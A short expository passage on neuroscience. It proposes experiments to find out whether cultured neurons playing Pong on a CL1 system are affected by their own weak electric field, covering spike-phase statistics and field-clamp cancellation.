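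The effect might be very small. If the results of the 2011 experiments on cortical slices scale down to a 0.06 V/m field, a spike would be only about 2 percent more likely at the best phase than at the worst. Detecting this in one neuron would take around 300,000 spikes, or more than a day of recording at three spikes a second. Cells pointing in opposite directions should prefer opposite phases, so simply pooling spikes from many neurons would not solve the problem. Researchers would need to find each neuron's preferred phase in one part of the recording and test it in another.

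A second experiment could test whether the field contributes to learning. While a culture played Pong or searched the grid, researchers would cancel its slow field with a field clamp and use an unrelated field as the control. The CL1's electrodes are about a third of a millimetre apart on average, which is probably too far for accurate cancellation, so the experiment would need a denser array.

If cancellation reduced scores or slowed learning more than the unrelated field did, the culture would be using its own field. If scores and learning speed stayed the same, and the recordings showed that the cancellation had worked, the culture would be performing the task through its synapses and other local interactions.
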